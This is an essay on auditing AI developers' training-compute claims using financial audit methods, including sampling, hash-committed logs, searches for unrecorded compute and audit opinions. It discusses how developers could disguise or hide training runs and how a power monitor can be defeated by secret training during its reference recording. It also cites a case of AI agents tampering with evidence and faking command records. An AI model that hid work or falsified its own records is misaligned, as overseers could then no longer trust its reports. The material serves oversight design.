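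A surprise request might ask for every job that ran on one random day, but this is a much weaker test by itself. A hidden run that used the whole cluster for under six and a half days would escape it more than 90% of the time. ISA 530 discourages using this kind of block selection to draw conclusions about a whole population, because neighbouring items tend to be similar.

Some draws will land on chips that the developer says were idle. In Larsen and Dean's example split, 7% of compute is idle, which would be 15 million chip-hours here. That is almost exactly the amount that could change the audit's conclusion, so the auditor should ask for power or temperature readings before accepting that a chip was idle.

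### Recognising a misdescribed job

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor recognises hidden work whenever a draw selects it. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, the chance of detecting hidden work on each draw falls from 10.1% to 5.07%, and the same formula gives 58 draws. The table shows how many draws the auditor needs for 95% confidence as the recognition rate falls. Its last column covers hidden work of 7.7 million chip-hours, the stricter working limit for this claim.

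| Share of hidden work the auditor recognises | Draws if 15.4 million are hidden | Draws if 7.7 million are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 58 |
| Half | 58 | 117 |
| A quarter | 117 | 236 |
| A tenth | 295 | 590 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that each draw gives the auditor an independent chance of noticing hidden work. A developer hiding a training run would probably use the same cover story for every part of it, and an auditor who believes the story once is likely to believe it 58 times. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the auditor sees through the story, and the result is the same for every draw. Then 29 draws would expose the hidden work about 48% of the time, and 1,000 draws would expose it 50%. Recognising a misdescribed job is therefore harder than sampling one, so an auditor with a fixed budget should usually examine 29 or 58 chip-hours thoroughly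 rather than draw more.

The PCAOB warns that an auditor may test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. Until an amended paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026, its standard also says that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems too optimistic for compute records. A false invoice usually conflicts with something outside the company, but two training jobs for different models may use the same code, data and chips and differ only in the files they read and write.

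For each chip-hour, the auditor should therefore find out which saved parameters the job loaded, what it saved, and which later job used the result. If the output went into the released model, the job belongs in the count unless the counting rules exclude that kind of work. When the output is text, as with synthetic data, the auditor has to trace it into a training dataset, which takes longer.

The log that Larsen and Dean propose would help with some of this, because each research job's entry would link to any jobs it started and to the AI agent, if any, that started it. But their template has a model field only for inference, not for research jobs, so an auditor testing a claim about one model should ask the developer to add one.

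Some researchers are more confident that outsiders can recognise disguised work. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study developers that split or modify workloads to avoid regulation, and derive a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. Evidence from hardware is also encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU while it was idle, training or running inference. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, which were idling and inference, so the method needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 episodes,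 with a median delay of three seconds.

Readings from current sensors could settle whether a chip that the developer calls idle was training. They would do little to expose the most likely disguise, in which the developer admits that the chip was training but names a different model. The sensors must also be in place during the 90 days, since nobody can measure the current afterwards. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so for now the readings are more useful for checking particular chip-hours than for watching a whole cluster.

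Kimpson also shows how the method can fail. If the recording of permitted work leaves out idle time, the monitor raises an alarm for almost all later idle time, which makes the mistake obvious. If the operator secretly runs training during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and miss it later, with nothing to reveal the error. An auditor using such a monitor should therefore choose when the reference recording is made and know exactly what is running at the time.

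Auditors could also measure how often they recognize a misdescribed job. Before the audit, an engineer from outside the team could prepare 20 misdescribed jobs, mix them with honest ones and see how many the auditors find. If they find 14, or 70%, the formula gives 41 draws. The test would cover only the tricks the engineer thought of, so 41 should be a minimum.

Examining 58 sampled chip-hours at half a day each would take 29 working days. Software could read job descriptions and give each a suspicion score, but the auditor wouldn't know in advance how accurate the scores were at a new company. The method of Shekhar and colleagues uses scores that predict what human reviewers find and learns to ignore those that don't. It also lets the auditor check the result after each draw and stop early without losing 95% confidence. An auditor who extends an ordinary sample until it looks acceptable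 does lose it. The method assumes that an error can't exceed the recorded amount, which holds for the unclaimed hours too, because a job recorded as 50,000 chip-hours of other work can hide at most 50,000 chip-hours of training.

### Fixing the records before the draw

Random sampling is unreliable if the developer can rewrite a record after learning that the auditor has chosen it. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for governments to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in the chip's memory. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained each fingerprint. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips without inspectors knowing.

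*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that keeps the random check but doesn't require new chips. Devices attached to the data centre's network record the traffic between machines and calculate hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. The inspector receives only the signed hashes, and the data stays with the developer. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to load the matching data into a secure system, which reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose. If the developer had altered the data, its hash would no longer match the one the inspector received.

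A compute auditor could use the hashing without the network devices. At midnight each day, the developer would send the auditor one hash covering that day's 2.4 million chip-hour records, for a total of 90 hashes over the period. If the developer arranges each day's records in a hash tree, in which each hash combines two below it, it can prove that a single record belongs to that day by supplying 22 other hashes, without revealing the rest of the log. The auditor should draw the random sample only after the last day's hash arrives.

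This would stop the developer from changing a label later, but not from entering a false label on the day. Cankaya's network devices would partly solve this, because they record the traffic itself rather than what an engineer typed into the scheduler. They would also cost far more than 90 hashes. He wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

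Cankaya's design is for a treaty between rival states, and he expects that checking only a model's total training compute would not prevent covert AI development. That is a reasonable concern for a treaty, but California's law is narrower and depends mostly on the total. His point about accidental mismatches applies to both. A hardware fault can stop a hash from matching, and a cheater could blame any mismatch on such a fault. The auditor and the developer should agree in advance how to investigate mismatches and test the system to see how often faults cause them.

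### The random draw in the allocation proposal

Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies publish a compute report about every two weeks. Each report would give the split of the company's compute, the method behind it, any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from research that doesn't advance AI capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. They want companies to publish the reports where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety framework that California already requires and later in financial filings or under a dedicated regulation.

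Thirty draws are enough for the category they cover, which in the example is 4% of compute, or about 9 million of the invented developer's chip-hours. If all 30 projects were genuine and the auditor could be trusted to recognise a false one, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than a tenth of the category, under a million chip-hours, was misdescribed. But the sample leaves out the 138 million chip-hours of capabilities research, which is the natural place to hide part of one model's training. To check the developer's claim, an auditor would have to sample from all 152 million unclaimed chip-hours.

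Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Drawing enough projects to reach that figure is easy. If the auditor recognised every false description, 49 draws that turned up none would rule out a 6% error with 95% confidence. Achieving the 6% limit therefore depends mainly on how well reviewers classify the work and whether all of it is logged.

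If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, it equals 13 million chip-hours for the hypothetical developer. Adding these to the claimed 64 million gives 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the 10^26 threshold. An audit with that margin couldn't show that a developer reporting more than about 66 million chip-hours, or 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, was below the threshold.

### When rare audits deter cheating

A regulator is unlikely to audit every developer this thoroughly every year, so it would help if the chance of an audit discouraged cheating. In an economic argument that goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking it, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is large. Suppose a regulator audits one developer in ten each year, and each audit has a 95% chance of exposing 15.4 million chip-hours of hidden work. A developer that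 hides that much has a 9.5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must exceed about ten and a half times the gain to deter it.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, examine whether this argument holds when the cheater can hide or alter the evidence. Their model is about AI agents, but they say its mechanisms also apply to people. In the model, rare random audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't find out before acting whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

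Fines under compute laws may be too small to deter underreporting. For a large provider of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act caps the fine at 3% of global revenue. With a 9.5% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most about 0.3% of revenue, and a developer that would gain more than that by underreporting its compute to stay below a threshold might take the risk. The threat of reputational damage would add to the deterrent, though by how much is hard to say.

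Keeping the audit selection secret matters more when audits are rare. Gans and Holden find that if an agent can pay to learn whether it will be audited, there is a minimum audit frequency that heavier penalties can't reduce. If a regulator that audits one developer in ten made its choice in January and the name leaked, the audit would have little effect on the other nine, so the regulator should choose after the training period has ended.

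If a violator can erase the evidence for less than the violation is worth, no fine or audit frequency will deter every violator. An administrator who can delete a job record in a few seconds is in that position, so the daily hashes would do more for deterrence than doubling the fine. Gans and Holden also find that stricter auditing makes the remaining violators hide their conduct better, so auditors can catch a smaller share of them. If a regulator doubled its audits and found fewer hidden runs, it could not conclude that fewer existed.

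According to Gans and Holden, agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter the evidence of the main violation but failed. The penalty was too small, since a disqualified agent lost no more than the credit for its task, and the grading method was fixed too early, which gave agents a reason to discover it. Some agents had still found ways to make a record of computer commands show actions they hadn't taken. Where AI agents launch training jobs, a job record could be false without any manager having ordered it, so the auditor should check agents' records as carefully as engineers'.

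Under ISA 530, if the auditor can't test a selected item and has no suitable alternative, the item counts as a misstatement. The PCAOB is slightly more lenient and lets the auditor leave the item untested if counting it as a misstatement wouldn't change the conclusion, but it also has the auditor consider what the missing evidence implies about fraud. ISA 530's stricter rule is better for compute because a sampled chip-hour with no surviving record would count as training for the model, so the developer would gain nothing by deleting the log.

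## Looking for compute left out of the records

Random draws from the 216 million chip-hours can expose a misdescribed job, but only on chips the auditor knows about. If the hypothetical developer had used another 7,100 chips that appear in none of its records, the auditor could find no errors in any draw, yet the model's training compute would still exceed 10^26 FLOP. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company leaves a supplier's bill out of its books. They start with evidence from outside the books and check whether the books include it, a procedure called the search for unrecorded liabilities.

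### Working back from outside the books

The auditor first looks at payments and invoices from after the year ended. If the company paid a supplier $3 million on January 20, the auditor reads the invoice. If the supplier did the work in December, the company owed the money at year-end, and the auditor checks that the December accounts include the debt. The auditor does the same for invoices that arrived in January and are still unpaid. The auditor also checks the supplier list for regular suppliers with no recorded debt, and reads contracts, leases and board minutes for promises to pay.

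| Starting point | Question about debts | Question about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Payments after the period | Did the company record the debt in the right year? | Does a cloud bill paid in month four cover chip-hours from the 90 days that the log omits? |
| Supplier list | Does the company owe money to a supplier with a zero balance? | Which suppliers rent or sell chips, and does the 216 million include each one's capacity? |
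| Contracts, leases and minutes | Has the company promised payments that it hasn't recorded? | Does any agreement give the developer chips that the log omits? |
| Deliveries | Is there a bill for everything that arrived? | Did any dataset or saved model arrive from outside, and whose chips produced it? |

Checking deliveries matters more when looking for unrecorded compute than for unrecorded debts, because compute provided for free leaves no payment to trace. The auditor can list every dataset and saved set of parameters that went into the released model. If the list includes a million synthetic maths problems that no job in the log generated, they were generated on someone else's chips.

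A developer's counterparties sometimes publish information that the developer hasn't. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, reconstructed Anthropic's finances in June 2026, while the company's draft share-offering document (the S-1) was still confidential. A reported compute contract worth $1.25 billion a month had appeared in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic wasn't necessarily hiding anything, but someone who read only its own publications would have missed a very large supplier.

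Bank payments are a weaker starting point when the chip supplier also lends the customer the money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom's notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. An auditor who checked only bank payments could miss chips rented this way, so the auditor would also need the lease and loan agreements.

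These methods will not find a data centre whose costs never passed through the developer's accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres separately from unexplained use of known ones. Its tools for checking states include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. An auditor has no intelligence agency, but it is harder for a company than for a state to build a data centre without leaving invoices.

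### Comparing spending with recorded hours

Auditors can also check whether a total is plausible given other facts. In a substantive analytical procedure, the auditor independently estimates what a figure should be, decides how large a difference to accept, and investigates anything larger. CPA Practice Advisor (2024), an accounting trade publication, gives the example of an auditor who estimates a company's interest expense from its debt and the year's interest rates, then compares the estimate with the recorded amount. If the difference is too large, the auditor asks managers to explain it and checks their explanation against other evidence.

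For compute, the independent figure can come from spending. Suppose the invented developer's audited accounts show that it spent $500 million on compute during the 90 days, and the auditor understands that it paid about $2.00 per chip-hour:

$500,000,000 ÷ $2.00 = 250,000,000 chip-hours

The developer recorded 216 million chip-hours, 34 million fewer than the estimate. That gap is more than twice the 15.4 million that would put the model over the threshold, but it depends heavily on the assumed price. If the average price was $2.10, the same money bought only 238 million chip-hours. A ten-cent error therefore moves the estimate by about 12 million, nearly the amount the auditor is looking for. The bills may also include storage and networking, and the table shows the gap if these made up 5% of the spending.

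| Price per chip-hour | Storage and networking | Chip-hours implied (millions) | Gap from the 216 million recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | None | 263 | 47 |
| $2.00 | None | 250 | 34 |
| $2.10 | None | 238 | 22 |
| $2.00 | 5% of spending | 238 | 22 |
| $2.10 | 5% of spending | 226 | 10 |
| $2.20 | 5% of spending | 216 | None |

With a rough price, the comparison can support the statement that the developer's fleet is about the size it reports, and it could expose an undisclosed cluster half that size. It can't support an opinion that fewer than 15.4 million chip-hours are missing, and a gap of 34 million chip-hours doesn't prove that any are. Even a perfect match proves little, because 7,100 chips that a provider lent for free wouldn't add to the $500 million.

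The auditor can make the estimate more precise by calculating it separately for each contract, chip type and month, using prices from signed agreements. If the average price is right to within two cents, the error falls to about 2.5 million chip-hours. At that level of detail, the auditor is more or less recalculating the invoices, which is slower but provides much better evidence.

Auditors often skip that effort. Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said in 2024 that the board had seen auditors fail to develop expectations precise enough for the comparison, CPA Practice Advisor reports. That June the PCAOB proposed a stricter standard that would, among other things, stop auditors from basing their expectation on the company's own figure. The PCAOB calls this circular auditing, and an auditor could easily do it by accident with compute. The developer's finance team might tell the auditor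 that the average price was $2.31 per chip-hour. If the team got that price by dividing $500 million by the 216 million chip-hours in the records, the auditor's expectation will match the records whatever the true number of chip-hours.

The proposal also capped the difference an auditor may accept without investigation at tolerable misstatement. In its *Comment Letter* (2024), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, asked the board to drop the cap. EY (2024) argued that the limit should depend on the auditor's judgement about how much evidence the procedure must supply alongside other tests. That is reasonable when other tests cover the same risk, but few cover missing compute. The developer's tolerable misstatement is 7.7 to 11.5 million chip-hours, so a cap would oblige the auditor to investigate the 34 million chip-hour difference. Without a cap, an auditor who knew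 the price was approximate could set the limit at 40 million and not investigate.

An auditor can also use electricity to estimate how much compute to expect, without relying on prices. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's total compute from sensors such as power meters and checking that declared uses add up to it. If each of the developer's chips drew 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included, 216 million chip-hours would take about 302 gigawatt-hours, and another 15.4 million would add about 22. But an error of 0.1 kilowatts per chip would change the total by about the same amount. Power readings would therefore need careful calibration to give a better estimate than prices, and a meter at one site can't detect chips at another.

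### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, disclosed its compute spending in its 2026 share offering. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing gives outsiders better information than they had before, when Epoch AI, a research group, had to take its breakdown of Anthropic's spending from press reports.

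Anthropic's auditors had examined its 2025 accounts, but the 2026 results in the filing were unaudited, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out. The first-half split is therefore management's estimate of how to divide an unaudited total.

Even an audited split would not show whether any one model crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. At the invented price of $2.00, half of $8.945 billion would buy about 2.2 billion chip-hours. In that time, the invented developer's chips at 35% utilisation could perform roughly 28 times the threshold number of operations. Anthropic could have spread that compute over dozens of models and experiments that each stayed below the threshold, or trained several models far above it. The split is consistent with Kaplan's statement that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, but it would be equally consistent with most of them taking more.

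A financial auditor also has little reason to look further. The auditor will test the boundary between research and customer service, because moving cost across it changes the profit margin that investors see on each sale, but moving cost from one model's training to another's doesn't change the accounts. The auditor's tolerance for error is set in dollars, and an error of 1% in the first-half compute cost would be $89 million. At $2.00 per chip-hour, that is about 45 million chip-hours, almost three times what the invented developer would need to exceed the threshold.

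Converting Anthropic's dollars into chip-hours would be harder than the invented example suggests. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and that its own software decides which jobs run on which. Each kind of chip has its own price and peak speed. Prices also vary over time. The newsletter Analytics Drift reports that SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June, while Anthropic was still moving onto SpaceX's machines. For the third quarter, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the total at nearly $10 billion, and Strauss and O'Reilly say that $5 billion of short-term compute cost far more than compute under the long-term contracts. If the invented developer had spent half of its $500 million on chip-hours at $3.00 each, it would have bought 208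 million chip-hours instead of 250 million.

Anthropic's shift from cloud services to leasing further weakens the link between expense and compute use. A company records the expense of cloud services as the capacity becomes available, but it spreads the cost of leased equipment over several years, so a quarter's expense no longer tracks that quarter's use. An auditor of a developer that leases would do better to count the machines than to rely on expenses.

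The filing is more useful as a list of suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it names Anthropic's compute partners and the sums committed to each, including about $115 billion with Google Cloud as well as the Broadcom leases. An auditor could look for each partner's chips in the compute log, but would need to check which categories of commitment the list includes. Forlini puts total commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion and Parekh at about $800 billion, probably because Parekh includes the equipment leases. An auditor who started from the smaller list might leave out Broadcom.

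### Affiliates, partners and contractors

A developer can keep complete records of its own compute and still leave out training that somebody else did for it. Accounting rules address a similar problem because companies have hidden debts in entities they influenced but didn't include in their accounts. Enron did this with partnerships, and when it corrected its accounts in November 2001, its reported debt for 2000 rose by more than $600 million.

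Accountants call two parties related if one controls the other or can significantly influence it. Under American accounting rules, a company's related parties include its subsidiaries, its senior managers and anyone who owns more than 10% of its voting shares. The company must disclose its dealings with them because the terms may differ from those that unrelated parties would accept. The PCAOB's standard, AS 2410, requires the auditor to test whether the company's list of related parties is complete, not just review how managers compiled it. For example, the auditor might search company registers for shared directors and ask who guarantees a supplier's loans.

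The voting test could miss the relationships that matter most for compute. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Rijo reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A cloud provider with 12% of a developer's shares and no votes would fall outside the 10% rule, though it might still count as related if it could influence management. A compute law should define affiliates by what they supply and finance as well as by their voting power.

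Disclosing how much a developer paid each compute supplier would help as much as disclosing the suppliers' names. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, about 81% of its cost of revenue in 2025. With a figure like that, an auditor can compare payments to one supplier with the chip-hours logged for it.

Group accounts can also leave out compute used for a model, because they combine only a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. If the invented developer owns 40% of a joint venture but doesn't control it, the group's accounts will show the value of the stake and a share of the profit or loss, but not the venture's chips. An outside contractor will appear only as a cost. If a contractor spent 16 million chip-hours generating synthetic data and sold the result for a fixed fee, the developer might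 file the invoice under "data". The European Commission's rules count compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, so the model's total would be 80 million chip-hours, or 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. The auditor should therefore ask for records from everyone who contributed to the model, including those outside the group.

A developer usually can't order a joint venture or contractor to open its logs, so it should secure that right when they sign the contract. For example, a developer that buys training data could make access for auditors a condition of the purchase.

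### Using another auditor's work

Large corporate groups usually have more than one audit team. When a foreign subsidiary has its own auditor, the group's auditor must decide how far to rely on that firm. Under ISA 600, the international standard on group audits, the group auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion. It must be satisfied that the other firm is competent and independent, be involved enough in its work to judge it, and set it a lower materiality limit than the group's, since small errors in several subsidiaries add up. American rules also let the group auditor divide responsibility with the other firm, in a report that states how much of the company that firm audited.

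Parmalat's main auditor, Deloitte, relied on Grant Thornton's work on the group's Cayman subsidiary, so Deloitte didn't itself examine the subsidiary that held the largest asset in the fraud.

Suppose a subsidiary runs 20,000 of the hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips, or 43 million chip-hours, and a local firm audits them. The lead auditor could accept that firm's work if it used the same counting rules, had no financial interest in the developer, and let the lead auditor read its files and repeat some tests. The local firm's error limit might be 4 million chip-hours, compared with 7.7 million for the whole claim. If the local firm counted only "training" jobs while the claim also covered synthetic data, its audit would miss part of the claim, however careful it was.

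The financial auditor's opinion covers dollars, not chip-hours. The compute auditor can rely on it for total spending if the accounts cover the same 90 days, or can ask to see the financial auditor's work on individual invoices. Seeing that work requires the developer's consent, and audit firms often set conditions before sharing their files. ISAE 3000 would also require the compute auditor to be involved enough in that work to accept responsibility for using it.

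For rented chips, the provider may already have hired an auditor to test its controls. Cloud companies commission such reports so that each customer's auditor doesn't have to visit the data centre. A report that only describes the controls at one date is little use here. A report on tests carried out over several months could help show that chip-hours were metered accurately, if those months include the 90 days and the tests cover the metering system. Many such reports cover security instead.

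## Weighing the errors found and writing the opinion

After testing, the hypothetical developer's auditor has clear mistakes, disagreements about the counting rules, and estimates drawn from a sample. The auditor must combine these into one opinion on the 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP figure.

### Listing the misstatements

The auditing standard ISA 450 requires auditors to keep a running list of the errors they find. The UK version, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), lets them leave out only errors that are "clearly trivial", meaning far smaller than a material error. An auditor who is unsure whether an error is clearly trivial lists it.

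The same standard sorts misstatements by how certain they are. A factual misstatement is beyond doubt, such as a job logged at 100,000 chip-hours when machine records show 140,000. A judgmental misstatement comes from a management choice the auditor considers unreasonable, such as leaving 1.5 million chip-hours of late fine-tuning out of the count. A projected misstatement is the auditor's estimate of the errors in unexamined records.

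Suppose the auditor sets the cut-off for clearly trivial errors at 160,000 chip-hours, 5% of the 3.2 million limit for the reported total. The 40,000 chip-hours missing from that job would fall below it. But if the job came from a sample, the auditor can't ignore the error, because the job also represents others that weren't sampled.

### One wrong record out of 80

The 80-record sample selected one chip-hour in every 800,000. Suppose 79 records are right and the other is the job that should have read 140,000. A job logged at 100,000 had one chance in eight of selection, so the auditor treats it as standing for eight such jobs, each 40,000 short. The error is 40% of the recorded size, and the usual calculation applies that percentage to the interval:

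projected misstatement = 0.4 × 800,000 = 320,000 chip-hours

This is the best single estimate, and it is only half a percent of the 64 million. The sample may have been lucky, though, so the auditor also works out an upper limit at 95% confidence. With no errors, the limit would be 3.00 times the interval, or 2.4 million. One error raises the factor to 4.75, because a sample that should contain 4.75 errors on average has about a 5% chance of showing one or none. The record was only 40% wrong, so the auditor counts 40% of the increase:

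2.4 + (4.75 − 3.00) × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.96 million chip-hours

The errors total 2.96 million chip-hours, which is above the working limit of 2.4 million and below the overall limit of 3.2 million. The auditor can't sign yet, because more than 0.24 million chip-hours of other errors in the claim would take the total past the overall limit. ISA 450 requires the auditor to reconsider the audit plan when the errors found so far approach materiality. If the disputed fine-tuning is also counted as an error, the total rises to 4.46 million, which is above the overall limit.

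The missing hours could exceed even 2.96 million, because a job can be missing more hours than it logged. The auditor should treat the result as a reason to do more work, never as proof of an upper limit.

The auditor should find the cause of an error before deciding whether to sample more, because, as the Financial Reporting Council points out, it may come from a failed control or a widely used assumption. Suppose the job crashed and restarted, and the logging software recorded only the second run. The log could then understate the compute used by every restarted job. The auditor can ask the developer to review all of them and correct the log, but must then test the corrected records independently. If the review found 1.1 million missing chip-hours, the claim would rise to 65.1 million, or 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

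If nobody can find the cause, the auditor might draw another 80 records. That halves the sampling interval to 400,000, and if the new records are all correct, the upper limit falls to 1.48 million. The auditor should fix the size of the second sample before drawing it and not draw a third, or the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Correcting only the wrong record would remove 40,000 chip-hours from the list. The other 280,000 in the projection would stay.

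### Error or intent

The projection assumes that mistakes occur at random among the records. Someone who shortens records on purpose chooses which ones, and may choose those an auditor is least likely to sample. An auditor who finds one altered record therefore can't use it to estimate how many others exist.

The scheduler's history should help distinguish a software restart fault from deliberate understatement. If a crash report matches the missing hours, and jobs for unrelated models have the same gap, a fault is the likely explanation. Deliberate understatement would be more likely if someone's account had changed the recorded hours from 140,000 to 100,000 two days after the job ended, and had made similar changes only to jobs for this model. The direction of the errors wouldn't help here, because the restart fault would also lower the total every time.

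The 40,000 chip-hours amount to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the legal threshold, and no regulator would care about that quantity alone. But the manager who altered the record may also have supplied the list of cloud accounts, explained the 10 million chip-hours labelled "evaluation" and chosen which engineers the auditor met. All of that evidence is now doubtful. An auditor who can't replace it from other sources may be unable to give any opinion, even though the known error is only 0.06%.

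The auditor also has to be careful about whom to tell. Asking the scheduling team about an altered record gives whoever altered it time to hide other evidence, so the auditor should copy the logs and backups first.

### Asking for corrections

Under ISA 450, the auditor asks managers to correct every error on the list, even the small ones. This matters more for training compute than for most annual figures, because training compute accumulates. If the developer leaves 2 million chip-hours out of this claim and another 2 million out when it later fine-tunes the model, the total shortfall is 4 million, which exceeds the 3.2 million limit even though each omission is below it.

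If managers refuse to correct an error, the auditor must find out why and weigh the reason. A developer that promptly removes a job counted twice, but argues over every job left out, is probably biased towards a low total. The auditor then takes the uncorrected errors to the board, asks again for corrections, and gets a signed statement that managers consider the remaining errors immaterial. Managers who dispute an item may write their reasons into the statement. This would help a regulator separate arguments about distillation or synthetic data from arguments about what the chips did.

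A developer may propose offsetting errors, for example 3 million chip-hours counted twice against 3 million left out. The Financial Reporting Council allows some offsetting within the same balance, but only after the auditor has considered what other errors may be undetected. In a compute audit, the risk of undetected errors is a strong reason to refuse, because the known omissions are probably less than half of the total.

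### The four opinions

Once the list is final, the auditor chooses between an unmodified opinion (often called "clean") and three kinds of modified opinion. ISA 705 sets the rules for financial statements, and ISAE 3000 has the same four outcomes. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a material error or lacked evidence, and on whether the problem is "pervasive", meaning that it spreads through the accounts or undermines a reader's understanding of them as a whole.

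| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | A compute version |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence is sufficient and any remaining errors are immaterial | In our opinion, the reported 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP complies, in all material respects, with the stated counting rules. Errors that the developer did not correct come to 0.3 million chip-hours, which we consider immaterial. |
| Qualified | An error, or a gap in the evidence, is material but not pervasive | Except for the possible effect of one reseller's refusal to confirm its deliveries, the reported 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP complies, in our opinion, with the stated counting rules in all material respects. The reseller could have supplied at most 9 million unrecorded chip-hours, which would bring the total to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. |
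| Adverse | Errors are material and pervasive | In our opinion, the reported 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP does not comply with the stated counting rules, because it omits 16 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning. Including them brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. |
| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could hide errors that are material and pervasive | We do not express an opinion on the reported 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer had deleted its job logs for 40 of the 90 days, and we could not establish from other evidence what its chips were doing. |

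A qualified opinion suits company accounts better than it suits a compute claim. An auditor can doubt the value of one warehouse and still vouch for the rest of the balance sheet, but a compute claim is a single number compared with a legal threshold. If the doubtful item could carry the total over 10^26, an opinion that vouches for everything "except for" that item leaves the regulator unable to tell whether the model crossed the threshold. The auditor should give a qualified opinion on such a claim only if the gap has a reliable maximum and that maximum would leave the model below the threshold. The reseller's 9 million chip-hours would pass that test, but 16 million would not.

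A scope limitation arises when the auditor cannot get evidence it needs. If the developer causes the limitation, for instance by withholding a log, the auditor asks for the evidence again and tells the board if the developer still refuses. If the missing evidence could matter so much that a qualified opinion would be inadequate, the auditor should resign where the law allows, or else disclaim an opinion. Otherwise, a developer could get a mild qualification by refusing the most damaging request.

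### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest current practice at an AI company is the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In 2026, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's statements about its own risks and described both what METR's staff had seen and what they thought.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were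 limited. They also thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and examples missing from its public version lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

METR saw much more evidence for its November work. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said the uncertainty was high and that neither 1.3 times nor 3 times the earlier rate would surprise them.

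Readers can't retrace that judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

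A second November document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

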